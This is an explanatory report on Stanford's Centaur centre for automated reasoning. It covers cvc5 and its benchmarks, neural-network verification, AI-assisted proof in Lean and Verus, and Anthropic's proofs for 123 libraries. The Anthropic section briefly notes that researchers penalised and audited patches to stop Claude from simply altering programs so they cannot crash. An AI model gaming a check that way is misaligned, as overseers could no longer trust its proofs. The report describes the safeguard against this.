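Several rules limit what sponsors can gain. Centaur's researchers intend to release all their software under a licence that companies can easily use, such as the 3-clause BSD licence, so a feature that Amazon requests is also available to its competitors. The centre shares results from its retreats and site visits with all members and the public. A company can pay extra to support a research area or a named faculty member, but the director decides how to use the money, and the results are public. Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliates Programs* page says that shared guidelines protect academic freedom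 and that the programs are for "pre-competitive" research, meaning work done before companies compete over products.

These rules protect access to results better than the choice of problems, because work on a sponsor's request still takes time from problems no company has asked about. The director's control over extra money is also a weaker safeguard in Amazon's case, since the director holds a post at Amazon. None of this shows that Amazon has distorted the centre's research, and its requests may well have made cvc5 more useful to everyone. But an outsider can't easily tell which projects began with a sponsor's request.

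### cvc5

The main new solver of the founding period was cvc5. Barrett's profile dates the project from May 2021, and Barbosa and colleagues described it in a 2022 paper that won a best tool paper award at TACAS, a conference on software tools for verification. They built it on CVC4's code. The new name reflected a mostly new team and large changes to the solver since 2011.

cvc5 belongs to Iowa as much as to Stanford. According to cvc5's *People* page, Barrett and Tinelli lead the project together. Two of the five senior technical leads are at Stanford, and the others are at Iowa, Bar-Ilan and the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil.

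The largest change was a new system for producing proofs, which replaced CVC4's incomplete one. It covers nearly all of cvc5's theories, as well as the simplifications the solver makes before and during its search. The developers wanted the time needed to produce a proof to grow no faster than the solving time, and checking a proof to be easier than solving the original problem. cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, so users can check them in the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq. In 2022, Lean could check proofs for only some theories.

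cvc5 also gained a new method for nonlinear arithmetic, which involves products of variables. The method looks for ranges of values that cannot contain a solution and tries to cover every possibility with them. For example, suppose that x² ≥ 4 and x² ≤ 1. The first condition rules out every x between −2 and 2, and the second rules out every x below −1 or above 1. Together these ranges cover the whole number line, so there is no solution. With several variables, the solver has to combine such coverings across the variables.

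Another addition helps with quantifiers. CVC Lite had substituted terms it had already encountered, but sometimes the right term is not in the formula. For example, the statement "for every integer x, x ≤ a" is false, but substituting a for x doesn't refute it, because a ≤ a is true, whereas substituting a + 1 gives a + 1 ≤ a, which is false. cvc5 can build new terms like a + 1 from a grammar of allowed expressions, and it uses failed attempts to guide its choice. It has a more specialised method for linear formulas like this one, and uses the grammar for harder theories such as floating-point arithmetic.

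cvc5 translates formulas about fixed-width words into statements about individual bits, which it can pass to newer SAT solvers than the one built into CVC4. It can also translate words into integers, so that a 32-bit sum becomes ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder after division by 2^32. This avoids handling each bit separately and works especially well for proving that formulas about very wide words have no solution.

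Barbosa and colleagues compared cvc5 with CVC4 and Microsoft's Z3 on 379,750 problems from SMT-LIB. Each solver had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 20 minutes per problem. The table gives the totals and the results for some of the 18 categories.

| Problems | Number | Solved by cvc5 | Solved by CVC4 | Solved by Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 379,750 | 346,638 | 342,559 | 340,819 |
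| Nonlinear real arithmetic | 11,552 | 10,889 | 9,207 | 10,354 |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | 24,261 | 17,525 | 16,860 | 18,357 |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 9,765 | 8,619 | 8,778 | 8,464 |
| Text strings | 69,863 | 69,231 | 69,367 | 68,074 |
| Equality with quantifiers | 12,159 | 6,677 | 6,681 | 4,688 |

*The arithmetic and string problems shown here have no quantifiers.*

cvc5 solved 91.3% of the problems, compared with 90.2% for CVC4 and 89.7% for Z3. The three solvers never contradicted one another. About 40% of cvc5's gain over CVC4 came from nonlinear real arithmetic, where it had the new covering method. It did slightly worse than CVC4 in seven categories. In linear integer arithmetic the developers attributed this to changes they had made to support proofs, so better proofs had a cost in speed, at least at first.

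cvc5's overall lead over Z3 is less decisive than it looks. Z3 solved more problems in seven of the 18 categories, and a third of cvc5's lead came from one category, equality with quantifiers. The developers also ran cvc5 and CVC4 with settings from the SMT-COMP competition that try several strategies in turn for some kinds of problem, but mention no such settings for Z3. For a user, the results for their kind of problem matter more than the total.

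## How the research programme changed, 2023 to 2026

After 2022 Centaur kept developing its solvers, but AI took up a growing share of the talks at its annual meetings. Two of the ten research talks on the 2023 programme were about AI, compared with five of the eleven talks on the 2026 programme.

| Year | Research talks | About AI | About proof assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
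| 2024 | 9 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | 11 | 5 | 4 |

*One talk in 2026, and possibly one in 2024, counts in both columns.*

These figures exclude opening and closing remarks, lightning talks and a 2024 talk about Stanford courses for companies. A talk counts as being about AI if its title refers to machine learning, language models or neural networks. Two classifications were judgement calls. "Machine Assisted Theorem Proving", in Centaur's 2024 programme, does not count because its title mentions none of these, although its speaker, Leni Aniva, works on machine learning. A 2026 talk on autoformalization counts because the term usually means using AI to turn ordinary language into formal logic.

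The sample is small, and Centaur chose the talks for an audience of partner companies. The 2025 meeting is missing because the notice from Stanford (2025) gives its date, 23 September, but lists no talks. Barrett's other talks that year fit the trend. He gave one, "Verifiable Code Generation", at a meeting of Stanford AI Safety. *GSAI Seminar November 2025* (Lummis, 2025) announced another, "When AI met AR", which reversed the title of his opening talk in 2023, "When AR met AI".

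The use of AI also broadened. In 2023 and 2024, the talks on language models were about translating English into temporal logic, which expresses requirements about the order of events. By 2026, the topics included finding proofs and intermediate claims, and only one of the five AI talks that year was about verifying a neural system.

### Solvers and model checkers

The centre's blog suggests more continuity. Ten of the 17 posts that Centaur published between July 2023 and July 2026 are about SMT solvers. All five awards that the blog reports for 2026 went to work on solvers or model checking.

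Bitwuzla had its first official release in 2023. Like cvc5, it can break fixed-width words into bits, but this takes a lot of computation for arithmetic on wide words. Multiplying two 32-bit words involves about 1,000 products of single bits, and doubling the width quadruples that number. In 2024 Aina Niemetz, Mathias Preiner and Yoni Zohar found a way to avoid most of this work. For example, a formula might require that x be even and x × y be odd. The solver first replaces x × y with an unknown word t, and might find the values x = 2, y = 3 and t = 1. Since 2 × 3 is 6, not 1, it then adds a general fact about multiplication, such as that a product is odd only if both factors are odd. This fact contradicts the formula, so the solver can conclude that the formula has no solution without describing the multiplication bit by bit.

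One of the 2026 prize papers closed a gap in reasoning about constant arrays, which hold the same value at every index. If an array has infinitely many indices and holds 0 at all of them, writing 5 at a few can never turn it into the array that holds 5 everywhere, because some index still holds 0. But if it has only two indices, two writes are enough. Arrays indexed by machine integers always have a finite number of indices, so a solver for real programs has to handle the finite case.

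Another prize-winning paper combined Bitwuzla with Mallob, a system that spreads SAT solving over many processors. Earlier work by the PhD student Amalee Wilson had split SMT problems into parts and solved them in parallel. This was "no panacea", but it reliably improved a portfolio, in which several differently configured solvers run on the same problem. The group also worked on stability, because renaming a variable can turn a one-second query into a one-minute query. A 2025 paper proposed first rewriting every input into a standard form.

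Pono 2.0, the third prize winner, checks both safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two devices using a shared connection at once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request receiving a reply. Unlike a safety violation, a liveness violation requires an endless run, so a checker of finite systems looks for a loop in which the reply never comes.

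### Neural network verification

Work on verifying neural networks also continued. When Marabou 2.0, released in 2024, finds that no counterexample exists, it can in some cases produce a proof. VeriX, another Stanford system, uses verification to explain a network's decision. It looks for a set of inputs, such as certain pixels in an image, that guarantee the same answer if they are held fixed while the rest change slightly.

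Later papers covered other kinds of network. A 2024 post by Pei Huang covers quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers to save memory and energy. Huang's January 2026 post covers transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Transformers are harder to verify than the ReLU networks that Reluplex handled, because their attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input, so splitting into cases doesn't make the problem linear. Huang's method is a form of abstract interpretation, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible value.

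Samuel Akinwande gave the only talk on neural verification in 2026, about neural networks inside feedback systems, such as a network that steers a vehicle. Each output changes the vehicle's position, which becomes part of the next input, so any looseness in the bounds can grow at every step. Branch-and-bound, the technique in the talk's title, limits this growth by dividing the problem into smaller regions and bounding each one.

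### AI-assisted verification

In AI-assisted verification, a machine learning model writes code, specifications, intermediate claims or proofs, and a trusted tool checks them. For example, the specification for a four-bit counter might be that it never equals 7. The counter starts at 0 and rises by 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 14. A common approach is induction, which shows that a claim holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

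1. The checker tries the specification itself. This fails, because 5 satisfies "not 7" but the next value is 7. The counter never actually reaches 5, but the claim doesn't rule it out.
2. The model receives this failure and suggests a stronger claim, "the counter is below 7".
3. The checker rejects it, because 6 is below 7 but the next value is 8.
4. The model receives the new error and suggests "the counter is even".
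5. The checker accepts. Zero is even, every step keeps the counter even, and 7 is odd.

Daniel Mendoza's 2026 talk was about using AI to strengthen claims about hardware in this way. A wrong suggestion from the AI wastes time but can't produce a false proof unless the checker is faulty. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects their mistakes and they have to try again.

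Clover (2023) was an early system of this kind from Barrett's group. It started from code, a description in English and formal annotations, and tested whether each could be reconstructed from the others. It also used the verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) points out that Clover is limited by needing a formal specification from the start.

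The VeriStruct system does more of the writing. *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which Dill and Barrett co-authored, applies it to data structures in the programming language Rust, using a verifier called Verus. As an example of what the system has to write, suppose a simple queue has four slots, numbered 0 to 3, and holds two items, the first in slot 3 and the second in slot 0.

- The abstraction translates the slots into an ordinary list, here the item in slot 3 followed by the item in slot 0.
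- The type invariant is a condition that always holds, such as the queue having at most four items.
- The specifications describe each function in terms of the list. For example, adding an item puts it at the end.
- The proof code gives Verus intermediate facts that it can't find by itself.

The abstraction serves the same purpose as Abs in the equation that Burch and Dill used for processors in 1994, but a language model now writes the abstraction.

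A planner decides which of these parts VeriStruct needs to generate. Language models often misunderstand Verus's notation, so the prompts include guidance on syntax, and a repair stage corrects errors in the annotations. VeriStruct succeeded on ten of eleven modules and verified 128 of 129 functions, which is impressive, but eleven modules are a small test. VeriStruct also generates specifications itself, so the value of its proofs depends partly on how demanding those specifications are.

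### The work on Lean

Verus relies on an SMT solver, a large program that users have to trust. In Lean, a small core program checks every proof, no matter how the user or an AI system found it. Centaur has approached Lean through both solvers and machine learning.

Lean-SMT translates a Lean statement into an SMT problem and passes it to the solver cvc5. If cvc5 finds a proof, Lean-SMT rebuilds that proof inside Lean, so a mistake in cvc5 can't make Lean accept a false statement. This continues the work on checkable proofs that Barrett called for in 2019. Hanna Lachnitt has developed a similar connection between cvc5 and Isabelle.

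Pantograph supports the machine learning route by letting programs interact with Lean directly. One difficulty is that the parts of a proof can depend on each other. To prove that some number is greater than 2 and less than 4, Lean can create two goals, "? > 2" and "? < 4", with the same unknown in both. If a program solves the first goal with 10, the second becomes impossible. The program must therefore keep track of the link between the goals and be ready to go back and try another number.

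*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a further difficulty, which is that the number of possible next steps in a Lean proof can be enormous. Lean proofs usually consist of tactics, commands that transform the current goal, and many tactics need extra information, such as the name of an earlier theorem. Nazrin instead uses a small, fixed set of "atomic" tactics that can still prove every provable statement. To learn from existing proofs, it first breaks them down into these tactics. It then chooses the next tactic with a graph neural network, which works on the structure of an expression. Its proofs are probably longer, since each tactic does less. Aniva and colleagues demonstrated Nazrin on theorems from Lean's standard library and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. They could train and test it on consumer hardware.

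The Renaissance Philanthropy grant for Lean seems to cover both directions, since its title mentions both graph neural networks ("GNN") and SMT.

Barrett is also on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. According to slides from Lean (2026), CSLib is intended as a foundation for teaching, research and new verification projects, including AI-assisted ones. With a shared library, each project would not need to define the same basic concepts itself.

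### Can AI get the specification right?

AI makes the old problem of faulty specifications more pressing. If one model writes both the code and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed.

One response is to translate the specification back into English and look for differences. Suppose a rule lets managers approve expenses "below $1,000", and the model writes the formal condition "amount ≤ 1,000". A faithful translation back gives "up to $1,000", which reveals the error. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, which Daneshvar Amrollahi presented at the 2026 meeting, describes a method that also identifies which translation step failed and repairs only that step.

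Agreement is still weak evidence, though. A model that misreads a phrase when translating it into formal language may make the opposite mistake when translating it back, which hides the error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a successful round trip does not always mean the first translation was correct. Its own method compares the English and formal versions clause by clause in both directions, to check that neither contains a requirement missing from the other.

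Barrett, Thomas Henzinger and Sanjit Seshia took a broader view in *Certificates in AI: Learn but Verify*, published in December 2025. They argue for "certifiable machine learning", in which an AI system's output comes with evidence that others can check whenever it must meet an objective requirement. Barrett's blog post about the article gives three examples: self-driving cars should not crash, credit scores should not discriminate and chatbots should not hallucinate. Certificates help people trust that a system meets its specification, but someone still has to decide what the specification should be, and some requirements are harder to state formally than others. A proof that a car won't crash needs a model of the road and other drivers, and discrimination has several competing definitions.

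### Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries

By autumn 2026, AI companies were producing proofs on a scale that Centaur had not attempted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, reports proofs of security properties in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company.

The project avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) compiled each harness and its library into one program and automatically generated the claim that it never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote a proof for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the library and proved the claim for the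 new version. To stop Claude from simply changing a program so that it couldn't crash, the researchers penalised and audited such patches.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. By comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took experts about 20 person-years.

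Lim and colleagues argue that these proofs establish less than they appear to, because a harness usually tests only one way of using a library. In their example, a harness opens a 64-byte stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof that this never crashes is correct, but the library still has a serious bug. Its read function limits each request to the stream's total size instead of the bytes that remain, so if a user reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

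Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. These harnesses are harder to verify because the proof must cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that many existing harnesses check more than crashes, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. The proofs assume a single-threaded program and an accurate model of the processor and operating system.

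Solvers may remain useful despite this progress. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the researcher Fonseca writes that frontier models have a "superhuman ability to generate proofs", but thinks that cheaper, more limited methods based on SMT solvers may become attractive again if AI prices rise. Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro also uses the solver cvc5 to analyse specifications and generate tests, according to Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*.

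### &Truth

On 29 October 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, &Truth (pronounced "and truth") came out of stealth with $70 million in seed funding. Barrett had co-founded the company earlier that year. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* summarises the company's statement. &Truth is a public benefit corporation based in Palo Alto and Singapore. Barrett is co-chief executive with Chris Hsu, who previously ran the investment firm Kilometre Capital. The third founder, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, is chief science officer. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, announced that he had joined while keeping his role at the organisation that develops Lean. His post links to a New York Times feature on &Truth from the same day.

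&Truth plans to build on Lean and CSLib and to release its basic libraries as open source. It is also developing a "specification factory" to turn business requirements into formal specifications, so it faces the same translation problem as Centaur's researchers.

The company claims that AI makes verification at least 100 times faster and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, notes that the announcement included no benchmark results for either figure. It also named no investors. One of Sergey's projects suggests a smaller gain, at least with the models of early 2026. With Claude's help, he verified part of Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days, two of which went on proof strategies that still needed human insight. According to Lean's slides, the work would have taken five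 to six months without AI, so Claude's help made it four to five times faster.

Barrett appears to be running both Centaur and &Truth, which work on closely related problems. TrustList's summary describes him as directing the centre, Latent Space still called him a Stanford professor on 20 November, and there is no known announcement of a change in his role at Centaur. There is also no known public account of how he divides his time or the research between the two.
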